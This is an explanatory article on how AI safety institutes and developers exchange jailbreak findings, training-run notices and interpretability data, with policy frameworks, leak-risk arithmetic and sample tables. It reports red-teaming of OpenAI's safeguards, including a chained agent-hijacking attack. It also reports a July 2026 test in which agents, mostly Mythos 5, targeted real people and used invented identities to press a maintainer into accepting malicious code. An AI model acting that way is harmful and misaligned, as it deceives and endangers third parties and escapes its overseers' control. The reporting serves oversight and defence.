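# Sharing dangerous model responses, training notices and interpretability data between safety institutes and AI developers

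## What is exchanged, who exchanges it and why both sides hesitate

AI safety institutes and AI developers exchange confidential material so that governments can judge how dangerous an advanced model is and companies can fix the faults that government testers find. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, and a developer here is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. They exchange, or could usefully exchange, three kinds of material: records of harmful answers from models, advance notice of large training runs, and data about a model's internal workings. Publishing any of it could do damage, so they have to share it privately.

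One exchange with a fairly full public account began in May 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started attacking the protections that keep OpenAI's models from helping with biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, attacks that defeat a model's protections across a range of harmful requests. They produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI's engineers needed the attacks themselves to reproduce each failure, fix it and check the fix. OpenAI later used UK AISI's set of universal jailbreaks to measure the performance of its monitoring system. Some reports led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how the company enforced its policies, and some to further training of the programs that screen for harmful content.

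The teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August, and UK AISI tested again after each round of repairs. By the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the protections substantially stronger, but it does not give failure rates from before and after the repairs, so outsiders cannot measure the improvement.

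In the other direction, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its protections, model variants with some guardrails removed, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for violations. It also stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts.

### The organisations

UK AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was also once called an AI Safety Institute. NIST (2025) says CAISI's research and evaluations with UK AISI led to concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

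In the OpenAI work, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two flaws and at first thought they were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. As a regulator, it can legally require developers to provide information, whereas they share material with UK AISI or CAISI voluntarily.

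The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the national institutes. It dates from the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the EU is a member. According to UK AISI, the network met in Seoul again in July 2026 to work on common testing practice. Institutes also work together in pairs. For example, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. An institute can download and test such a model without asking anyone, so the difficulties of exchange mostly concern models that a company keeps on its own servers.

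Anthropic and OpenAI have published more than other developers about working with the institutes. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that its new research partnership with Google DeepMind included shared data access, and that the UK government's memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere contained commitments to work with the institute. Microsoft followed with a partnership in May 2026.

### What each side holds

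A released model usually has at least two layers of protection. The developer trains it to refuse certain requests and may also run safeguard classifiers, which are separate programs that flag or block harmful prompts and responses. Both institutes tested several versions of one such system, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

These layers get in the way of a tester who wants to know what the model could do without them. A refusal shows that the protection worked on that occasion, but not whether the model could have answered. Testers therefore ask for a safeguards-off model, a version with refusals or filters reduced or removed. A version without refusals is often called "helpful-only". In its October 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI asks for a helpful-only version alongside the version planned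 for release, and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes model configurations ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against one layer of safeguards after another. The company also showed them the classifiers' scores, so they knew how close an attempt had come to detection. Much of this work is pre-deployment testing, done while the developer can still change the product easily. In April 2026, UK AISI described testing whether pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 tended to sabotage safety research.

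Testing of this kind produces **dangerous-response datasets**, which are collections of prompts with the harmful answers or actions that a model produced, usually with labels and a note of the test conditions. The raw material is transcripts, the full records of individual runs, and both sides accumulate large numbers of them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that UK AISI searched about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, containing close to four million messages, after the security incident of July 2026 (discussed below). Anthropic, investigating incidents of its own, had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first automatic scan had picked out.

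A **training-start notice** is a report to a government, made before or early in a large training run, on the run's timing, scale and expected capabilities. The main argument for it is that it gives safety institutes more time to prepare and run tests. UK AISI chooses which models to test partly by how much computing power was used to train them, and it designs, reviews and approves its experiments before testing a new model. It estimates that a light automated round takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that the most intensive testing can take several weeks. An institute that learns of a model shortly before launch has to cut some of this work.

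**Interpretability data** records what happens inside a model as it runs. It includes activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each piece of text, and the tools that researchers build to read them. An institute might want such data because a model's answers can be a poor guide to its actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 frequently went ahead with attacks in simulated tests even where, when directly asked, it answered that doing so would harm real people. They worked from the model's actions, answers and written reasoning, all of which are text. It is unknown whether activations would have explained the mismatch, but a tester might ask for them to find out.

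OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 accounts deal almost entirely with dangerous model responses. Neither mentions a training-start notice or a transfer of activations. The closest they come to interpretability data is the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and Anthropic's classifier scores, and both describe the protections around the main model, not the model itself.

Institutes have valuable material and expertise of their own. They write secret test questions, and their experts write the marking guides and provide the scores used to calibrate the automatic graders. As state bodies, they can also draw on intelligence about who might attempt an attack and how. Anthropic names this expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling as a main reason for working with governments.

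### Sharing, giving access and publishing

News reports often don't distinguish between giving access to a model and handing it over. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* described OpenAI and Anthropic as having "turned over their models" to government researchers. The companies' posts describe access to systems, plus some documents, and neither mentions handing over a model's weights. The difference affects what the original holder can still do if something goes wrong.

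| | What the recipient gets | What the holder can still control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing material | A copy to keep | Only what the agreement and the recipient's good conduct secure | UK AISI's vulnerability reports to OpenAI |
| Giving access | The ability to query or inspect something that stays with the holder | Speed, scope and duration; the holder can cut the connection | Tests on safeguards-off models |
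| Publishing | The same text as everybody else | Nothing | UK AISI's public account of the July 2026 incident |

Giving an institute access to a model tends to lead to sharing, because every test run creates a new record. UK AISI's runs of Mythos 5 produced transcripts, and in October 2026 the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of what the model had done in them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that Anthropic carried out its analysis independently. An agreement that covers access but not the transcripts leaves out much of the sensitive material.

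The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing in its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. A defined event triggers an incident report, which goes one way to an authority, usually under a legal duty. A training-start notice doesn't fit neatly into either category. Like an incident report, it goes one way and a threshold may trigger it, but nothing has gone wrong when the developer sends it.

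### Why both sides hesitate

Each side has to check claims when the other cannot safely share all the evidence. If an institute tells a developer that its new model gave usable answers to 30 of 100 secret questions about biological weapons, the developer may reasonably suspect that the graders were too generous and want to see the questions and the marking guide. But the developer could then train the model to refuse those 100 questions, or the questions could end up in the training data by accident, and the next score would mean very little. The institute faces the same problem when a developer claims that its classifiers block nearly every attack. It can test the claim far better if it knows how the classifiers work, but that is also what an attacker would most like to know.

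Testers reveal information even through their queries, because a developer that runs the model can record them. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, and says that it still has to work out with companies how much to disclose without revealing its full method. But a developer that keeps no record of the tests cannot monitor them for problems, and must trust the institute to do so.

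The other main problem is that shared material could leak. An information hazard is a risk of harm from true information reaching someone who can misuse it, and a dataset of dangerous responses can contain two. The prompts show how to get past the model's protections, which is less dangerous once the developer has fixed the flaw. The answers may contain correct instructions for causing harm, which would still work after the fix. Other leaks would mainly help competitors, who could learn from a training-start notice when a rival's next model will be ready and how large it is, though a hostile state could use nearly all of the shared material.

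Companies also worry about their own governments. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing quickly loses value once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, and that a sharing scheme should not by itself trigger a duty to report. The Forum speaks for the companies, but the incentive it describes is real, because an engineer will write a less candid report if a prosecutor may read it. However, strong legal protections would also cover a company that used the scheme to hide a finding the public ought to hear about. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information among themselves, and the Forum is still exploring how to extend sharing to governments.

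For the institutes, security is now the more pressing concern. In 2024 UK AISI said that it ran penetration tests on its own systems, kept named lists of staff with access on a need-to-know basis, and used code names for each company and each testing exercise. These measures guard against people, but the trouble in July 2026 came from the models under test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on seven models, with internet access open and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In ten runs the agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise, and in the worst case an agent invented identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

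UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and the institute had built no monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran, so the activity was caught by general network monitoring. Anthropic later claimed that its own internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Still, a developer deciding whether to hand over a model with its safeguards off will want to know who is monitoring the tests.

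Institutes also worry about their independence. Their verdicts carry weight because they come from outside the company, yet the company supplies the model, the documents and often the explanations. *Safer together*, an essay on the international network that draws on work by the think tank The Future Society, warns of industry capture and lists the management of sensitive data among the obstacles to cooperation between countries. Government secrecy is a further complication, because an institute may know from classified sources why an answer is dangerous but be unable to tell the developer. In 2024 UK AISI was still working out how to disclose findings that touched on national security.

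Outsiders have reasons for concern that neither the institutes nor the developers are well placed to raise. Developers' logs hold private conversations with customers, some of them about health, crime or politics. A dataset drawn from those logs could give a government conversations that it would otherwise have needed legal authority to obtain. The jailbreaks in the 2025 exchanges came from testers, so they raise fewer privacy concerns. But UK AISI has suggested that realistic tests could take prompts directly from recorded interactions between inexperienced users and AI systems, without specifying whether those users would be study volunteers or a developer's customers. Outsiders also cannot check what the parties have agreed, because the terms of the CAISI and UK AISI agreements are largely unpublished.

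Both companies and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describe most of these exchanges as voluntary, so a developer can leave an institute out. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), relaying a Financial Times story, reports that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without first submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had skipped this step. Only US organisations received the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. The US government had banned exports of the previous generation over the summer before allowing access again, so the decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's. UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra that week.

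## Deciding what each recipient should get

Before any exchange, the sender has to settle who will get the material and in how much detail. Asking whether a particular file is safe to share is a poor way to start, because one finding can take many forms, from a full transcript to a one-line warning. It works better to start from the recipient:

1. Name the decision that the recipient will make with the material. If nobody can name one, send nothing.
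2. Find the least sensitive form of the material that supports this decision.
3. Check that form for proprietary content, meaning anything the developer would want to keep from a competitor.
4. Work out what someone could do with it if it leaked.

If step 3 or 4 turns up a problem, the sender can cut the material down further or send it to fewer recipients.

A UK AISI result from December 2026 shows how much recipients' needs differ. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed "Zero Energy", an attack on a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help. UK AISI published the findings on a Tuesday, but the Prime Minister had seen them before he spoke publicly about AI on the Monday, according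 to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, take outdated ones offline and rehearse their response to an attack. A hospital can follow that advice without seeing the commands the model typed, but OpenAI's engineers would need those commands to train a classifier to recognise them.

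The table applies the first two steps to some invented cases.

| Recipient and decision | Form that would support it | What the sender can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| A developer repairing a jailbreak | The attack prompts, the model version and the test settings | Most of the harmful answers, and any secret questions the attack did not use |
| An institute choosing whether to test a released model | The capability, the score and how sure the testers are | Prompts and transcripts |
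| A cyber-defence agency choosing what to advise | The kinds of system at risk, and how soon | The steps of the attack |
| An institute booking staff for a coming model | The expected test date and a rough idea of scale | Architecture and training data |
| An institute choosing whether to investigate a model's internals | Scores from a probe, a small program that reads activations | The activations themselves |

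The least sensitive form sometimes has too little detail to settle a dispute over an institute's score. The sender can then let the recipient pick a few transcripts to see, so that the sender can't choose only those that support its case. The sender should also check what the recipient already has. A test date reveals little by itself, but a competitor who also knows the model's expected scale and a capability score can infer a lot about it.

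### Thurnherr's three tiers

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) presents the last two steps as a flowchart. It covers only what the British and American institutes should share with the International Network, whose other members mostly have no leading developer at home and so depend on these two for information.

The first step in the flowchart is to establish that sharing would have a benefit, such as increasing trust between institutes, building up the abilities of less experienced ones, or bringing them closer to agreement about risks. Agreement also helps developers, who would otherwise face different expectations in every country. But it makes moving to wherever standards are weakest harder for them.

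The institute then checks whether the material includes sensitive or proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance research into more capable AI or increase national security risks. If the answer to both is no, it shares by default. If the answer is unclear, it decides case by case, depending on its government's priorities. Clearly sensitive material stays out of the network for now, although an institute might still share it with one trusted ally.

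| Thurnherr's tier | What she places in it |
|---|---|
| "No brainers": share by default | Lessons on running an institute, and research agendas; standards for evaluation and for risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area": decide case by case | Preliminary research; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; results of tests on released models, including tests that took place before release |
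| "High trust": keep from the network by default | Test results before the model's release; access to unreleased models; detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers; weights, proprietary datasets and algorithmic secrets |

Dangerous-response datasets, training-start notices and interpretability data have no entries of their own, but most of them are fairly easy to place. A training-start notice concerns an unreleased model, so it belongs in the high-trust tier. A forecast that draws on several notices without identifying any company could go in the grey area. Activations from a closed model probably count as proprietary model information. A dangerous-response dataset combines a method (the prompts) with results (the responses), so the sender may have to split it and decide on each part separately.

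Thurnherr accepts that her categories should be divided further. She also expects the tiers to shift. An institute withholds company information partly to keep developers cooperating, and their cooperation matters less once the law lets the institute demand the information.

A bigger gap is that both risk questions are about the material, not the recipient. The flowchart treats the network as a single destination, though its members surely differ in how well they can protect a file. It also leaves out some drawbacks of sharing that Thurnherr mentions separately. Preparing material takes staff time, and a strategy is harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it. If every institute uses the same test, they may also all repeat the same mistake. This last drawback is a reason against sharing even harmless material, so an institute that wants an independent second opinion on a result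 might ask an ally to design its own test before showing it the original.

### Evaluation methods and results before release

Detailed evaluation methods fall in the grey area because sharing them is both useful and risky. They include the tasks and the elicitation techniques, which testers use to draw out abilities that a model doesn't show when simply asked. Another institute can't repeat a test properly without them. But someone with bad intentions could use the same techniques to get dangerous help from a model, and a leaked task could end up in a developer's training data.

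Sharing the method in parts removes some of the difficulty. UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, is already open source. An institute could also share its scoring rules and a few retired tasks at little risk, and these would let an ally judge whether the test is sensible. It could reserve the live tasks and elicitation techniques for allies that have agreed to run the test themselves.

How sensitive each part is also changes over time. UK AISI had expected to use Zero Energy for several months, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it with about $50 of computing, TRT Haber reported. The test can no longer distinguish OpenAI's best model from a better one. It could still be useful for comparing developers, and the institute plans to try models from other companies, so there is a case for keeping the design secret a while longer. The transcripts may be more dangerous than the design. UK AISI said that the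 two models had done original security research of a kind it had not seen before, and a record of that research could help an attacker whatever happens to the test. An ally could reasonably receive the simulated network well before the winning attack.

Thurnherr puts the results of pre-release tests in the high-trust tier until the model comes out and in the grey area afterwards. An early leak would tell competitors what the new model can do, and the developer might then stop giving the institute access. These risks are serious, but the results are also most useful to other governments in the weeks before release. A country that learns of a jump in a model's hacking ability a month before release can spend that month fixing its systems.

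OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model went on sale about two weeks before the findings were published, so a government that relied on them for warning got none until customers were already using it. The delay probably did limited damage in this case. UK AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards and against a network with no human defenders, whereas OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protections against high-risk cyber assistance and required extra security vetting for wider access. But safeguards can fail, and UK AISI described its results as a lower bound on what the models could do.

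The procedure suggests a compromise. Before a model's release, an allied government has to decide whether to bring forward its security work. An institute could tell the government to do so by a certain month, and which kinds of system to start with, without naming the developer or giving a score. If that message leaked, it would still hint that a strong model was coming, but a competitor would learn far less from it than from the test report.

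### What other developers can receive

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a system for developers to report safety information to governments, each other and independent experts. Several coauthors worked at Google DeepMind, so the proposal partly reflects what a developer might accept.

They sort information by subject. Details of how a company builds and deploys its models go only to governments. For a current or upcoming training run, these include the model's architecture, the computing power, how data is collected and filtered, the human feedback and the training objectives. (Haydn Belfield has drawn up a separate list of what developers could report before training.) Information about risks, harms and the measures against them goes to governments, other developers and independent experts. This includes safety test results,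 accidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities, and descriptions of safeguards.

Developers receive information only if they contribute, which gives them a reason to join and prevents free-riding. A company can withhold its name from reports to competitors and experts, but a government with good security would get the full version. Kolt and colleagues admit that anonymity may fail when the tests reveal the company's identity. They also suggest that companies pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they report in good faith.

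Kolt and colleagues would share some information much more widely than Thurnherr would. She would keep detailed reports of break-ins at developers away from the network because they could expose weaknesses that thieves might use to steal a model. Kolt and colleagues would send complete reports of stolen or leaked weights to governments, rival developers and independent experts. They would give only governments the list of known vulnerabilities in the software and hardware that a developer uses. They seem to reason that everyone can learn from a past break-in, whereas a current weakness is mainly useful to an attacker. This only works if the developer has fixed the weakness behind the break-in, so a sender should check that before sending the report.

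Consent also explains some of the difference. In Kolt and colleagues' voluntary version, the developer chooses to disclose its own information, whereas Thurnherr's institutes would pass on information that others had entrusted to them. A developer may be willing to tell a rival about a near miss and still object if an institute tells ten foreign governments about it.

Sorting by subject alone can give recipients dangerous details they don't need, which the least-sensitive-form step helps to prevent. In the biosecurity appendix, the results that rivals and outside experts would receive include whether a model can explain how to obtain or make a pandemic pathogen. Elsewhere, Kolt and colleagues suggest documenting safety evaluations with the "underlying code and data". A rival deciding whether to test its own model for the same ability needs the finding and a description of the test, but not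 the model's answers. Kolt and colleagues list interception by attackers and misuse by the intended recipients as problems to solve, but the categories alone don't solve them. They also acknowledge that the subjects overlap. A technique for making a model follow instructions more reliably is a safety measure that also improves the product, so it could be sorted under either subject.

The companies' own agreement of March 2025 follows a similar division. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page gives its three categories:

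- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. Members can share details of suspected attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's ability to act autonomously.

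None of these categories covers training plans. In Kolt and colleagues' terms, the companies share information about risks and safeguards with each other but not about development, as one would expect of competitors who must also obey competition law.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum used some of this information to prepare guidance and evaluation datasets on prompts that have both legitimate and harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum says the exchange helped companies improve the security of their models, which may well be true, since an attack that works on one company's model could work on another's. However, the update does not give the number of items shared or describe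 any repairs that followed. Because the Forum runs the scheme, its own account of progress should carry limited weight.

The Frontier Model Forum planned to try the exchange with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models. It also wanted to create tools that would be too sensitive to publish but useful to a wider group of safety researchers and security staff. It aimed to set up further secure channels between industry, governments and others "as needed", but gave no date. An institute that wants the members' jailbreak collections therefore can't assume that it can get them through the agreement.

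### Passing material on to other governments

Onward sharing means passing received material to a third party, such as an allied institute or another agency. The original owner may never have assessed the people who then see the material, and each new copy could leak. A contract can require the owner's permission first, but whoever is passing the material on still has to decide whether to ask for it.

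Thurnherr notes that the chance of a leak rises with the number of recipients. A simple calculation shows how quickly. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the material in a given year, and that one recipient's leak has no bearing on another's. The chance that none of ten recipients leaks is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 82%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 18%:

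1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

If all ten keep their copies for three years at the same yearly risk, the chance rises to about 45%, which is a good reason to set a deletion date.

The 2% is illustrative, because nobody has published a leak rate for safety institutes. The assumption that leaks are independent is also probably false. Institutes may use the same software or cloud provider, so one successful attack could expose several of them. With ten recipients at 2% each, the yearly chance of at least one leak could be anywhere from 2%, if all ten always leaked together, to 20%, if no two ever leaked in the same year.

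Real recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak, and the weakest can account for most of the risk. Suppose nine institutes each have a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, and a tenth institute has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 27% with all ten, and under 9% without the tenth. So the sender gains more from finding the weak recipient than from removing one or two at random. It may still be able to keep all ten informed by giving the weak recipient a summary and the other nine the full file.

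Kolt and colleagues offer four tests for a government recipient. It should be able to protect sensitive information, understand it, act on it with adequate resources and legal authority, and do so impartially. Different agencies may meet these tests for different material, so a developer could send evidence about pathogens to a biosecurity agency and withhold it from the rest of the government.

The American institute is a difficult case under these tests. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a November 2026 Associated Press investigation carried by América TeVé, reported that CAISI had been renamed CAISSI, with "superintelligence" in the title. It has lost staff, has no permanent head, and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Two anonymous former officials said that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House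 office. Critics fear that political pressure could change or suppress its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. None of this shows that CAISI handles material badly, but it gives a sender reason to ask who else in the government will see the material and whether CAISI has enough people to use it.

In September 2026 the US government also tried to control what other governments received. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models,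 and said this was already policy for every new frontier model.

The account rests on unnamed officials, but from both sides, as a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not reply to either outlet. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, repeated Politico's account of the request and noted that both companies had launched new models two days before the story appeared. Anthropic's decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 fits the same policy, and Politico reported that the company appeared to have complied so far.

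The American position has some merit. Fewer people can leak a model in its most sensitive weeks if only one government has it, and a leak does less damage once the likely targets have repaired their systems. Thurnherr's framework would also keep unreleased models away from the network. But she allows for sharing with a trusted ally, and Britain, like the United States, has to decide what to repair before release. UK AISI also has about eight times CAISI's budget, and had it not been made to wait, its testers might have found flaws that the Americans missed.

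The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so it had early access to at least one important OpenAI model after the dispute. Narayan did not list every model under test, so it is unclear from his announcement whether the institute ever received Mythos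 5.1.

Asked how long the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Thurnherr had treated the British and American institutes as having similarly privileged access to developers, but the events of September suggest that Britain's access to American models depends on Washington as well as on the companies. An institute in that position would do well to ask for test results and training-start notices while it can, and to keep developing tests for publicly available models.

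Exchange between rivals is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the talks, said in November that it was meant to give rapid warning of serious incidents (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

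There is no public sign that the channel carries technical material such as model responses, training notices or interpretability data. As of mid-November, neither government had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the main AI result Bessent reported was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The governments had scheduled another round of AI talks for 27 November, according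 to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

A warning channel could be useful without any technical files. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power network by accident, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. It would need to know that the agents were out of control, which systems they had reached and how to block them. Washington could share this without revealing how the model works. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, and Thurnherr considers a shared definition safe to exchange by default.

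## Giving notice that a training run is starting

A developer can notify a government that training is starting before the model exists, so the government can act earlier than it could on any test result. Belfield (2025) recalls in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post.

The warning gives a safety institute time to prepare its tests, and it could also help other parts of a government. A national cyber agency can help protect the data centre from spies and saboteurs during the run. Police forces, schools and retraining services can prepare for the model's release. Belfield adds that governments want to know that nobody is conducting a secret or unsafe run on their territory.

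*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government write plans for specific AI emergencies, rehearse them in drills, and make sure that developers can protect model weights before they build a sufficiently capable model. All of this is easier if the government knows roughly when a training run will start. The paper also recommends basing inspectors inside the companies and regularly interviewing developers' staff, rather than relying on written reports alone. An interviewer can press for detail when an answer is vague.

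### Belfield's eight items

Belfield starts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. The companies agreed to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and to share details too sensitive for publication with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield lists eight things the companies could report before a training run. For most of them, he gives arguments for and against publication without deciding which are stronger.

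A training notice could reveal a company's performance and costs to competitors if it included the run's start and end dates, the expected compute (the total number of calculations in the run) or the expected capability, including whether the model will approach one of the company's own risk thresholds. But these three items would also be the most useful to outsiders. A college could plan around the dates, and researchers could use the compute figure to estimate the model's abilities and the run's emissions.

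A fourth item describes the training data, including whether it contains biological sequences and how the company guards against data poisoning. Companies treat their data as a competitive advantage. Belfield also notes the allegation that they fear exposing copyrighted material and giving evidence to people who might sue them. A government assessing biological risk mainly needs to know about the sequences, which a company can report without naming its suppliers.

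The fifth item is how the company will watch for risks during training, since a model can develop abilities that nobody predicted. A company could publish an outline if it does not reveal weaknesses to attackers. The sixth is the location, owner, energy source and total computing power of the cluster of linked machines that will train the model. Naming the site could attract attackers. Belfield thinks that secrecy here is fading anyway, because satellite images can show a site's power supply and a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training. The economic argument fails if companies also use such sites to serve customers. Where publishing the full details would raise the risk, he would still give them only to governments.

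His advice on the last two is clearer. A company should publish only enough about its physical, personnel and cyber security to confirm that it meets its commitments, and give governments the rest. It can be open about who will test the model, with what resources and for how long, because companies usually publish much of this after training.

Kolt and colleagues reserve such details for governments, but the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would let the public see almost all training runs immediately, mainly to improve decisions by governments and companies. It would also expose almost all algorithmic secrets, which would end most of the commercial secrecy that Belfield tries to respect.

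### A sample notice

This invented notice follows Belfield's list. The right-hand column is one cautious way to divide it.

| Item | Version for the government | Version for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 June to about 29 June | This summer |
| Compute | 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Data | 20 trillion tokens; no biological sequences; checks against poisoning | No biological sequences |
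| Expected capability | 60–75% on a named hacking test; may reach the company's cyber threshold | May approach the company's cyber threshold |
| Monitoring | Tests every five days, and the results that would stop the run | The company will test during training |
| Cluster | Site, owner, power source, 50,000 chips | Owner and power source |
| Security | Measures in place and known gaps | Security meets the company's commitments |
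| Evaluators | Names, staff, budget, four weeks of access | The same, without the budget |

The developer can calculate the compute before it starts:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is an approximate count of operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to correct it. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only these active ones. With 400 billion of them and 20 trillion tokens:

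6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The length of the run depends on the hardware. Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and that the cluster achieves 40% of this in practice:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

(4.8 × 10²⁵) ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) = 2.4 million seconds, or about 28 days

A government can use these links to check the notice. Belfield points out that dates, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be roughly in proportion, because scaling laws (regular patterns researchers have found between the size of a run and the model's performance) connect them. If the notice gave the same compute and dates but a cluster of 5,000 chips, the run would need about 278 days, longer than the dates allow. The institute would then ask whether the developer had left out a second site.

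A developer could hide half of its run by halving the tokens, compute and number of days it reports, and the figures would still agree with each other. A separate report from a cloud company that owns the cluster would be a much better check, and so would the site's electricity use.

Competitors can do the same arithmetic. Chip makers publish the top speed of their chips, so a rival needs very little else:

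| Leaked figures | What a competitor can work out |
|---|---|
| Compute and tokens | 400 billion active parameters, and so roughly what each answer costs to produce |
| Compute and parameters | 20 trillion tokens, and so how much data the developer has gathered |
| Parameters and tokens | The compute |
| Chips and dates | Compute of 3.6 to 6 × 10²⁵, if the competitor guesses 30–50% use |
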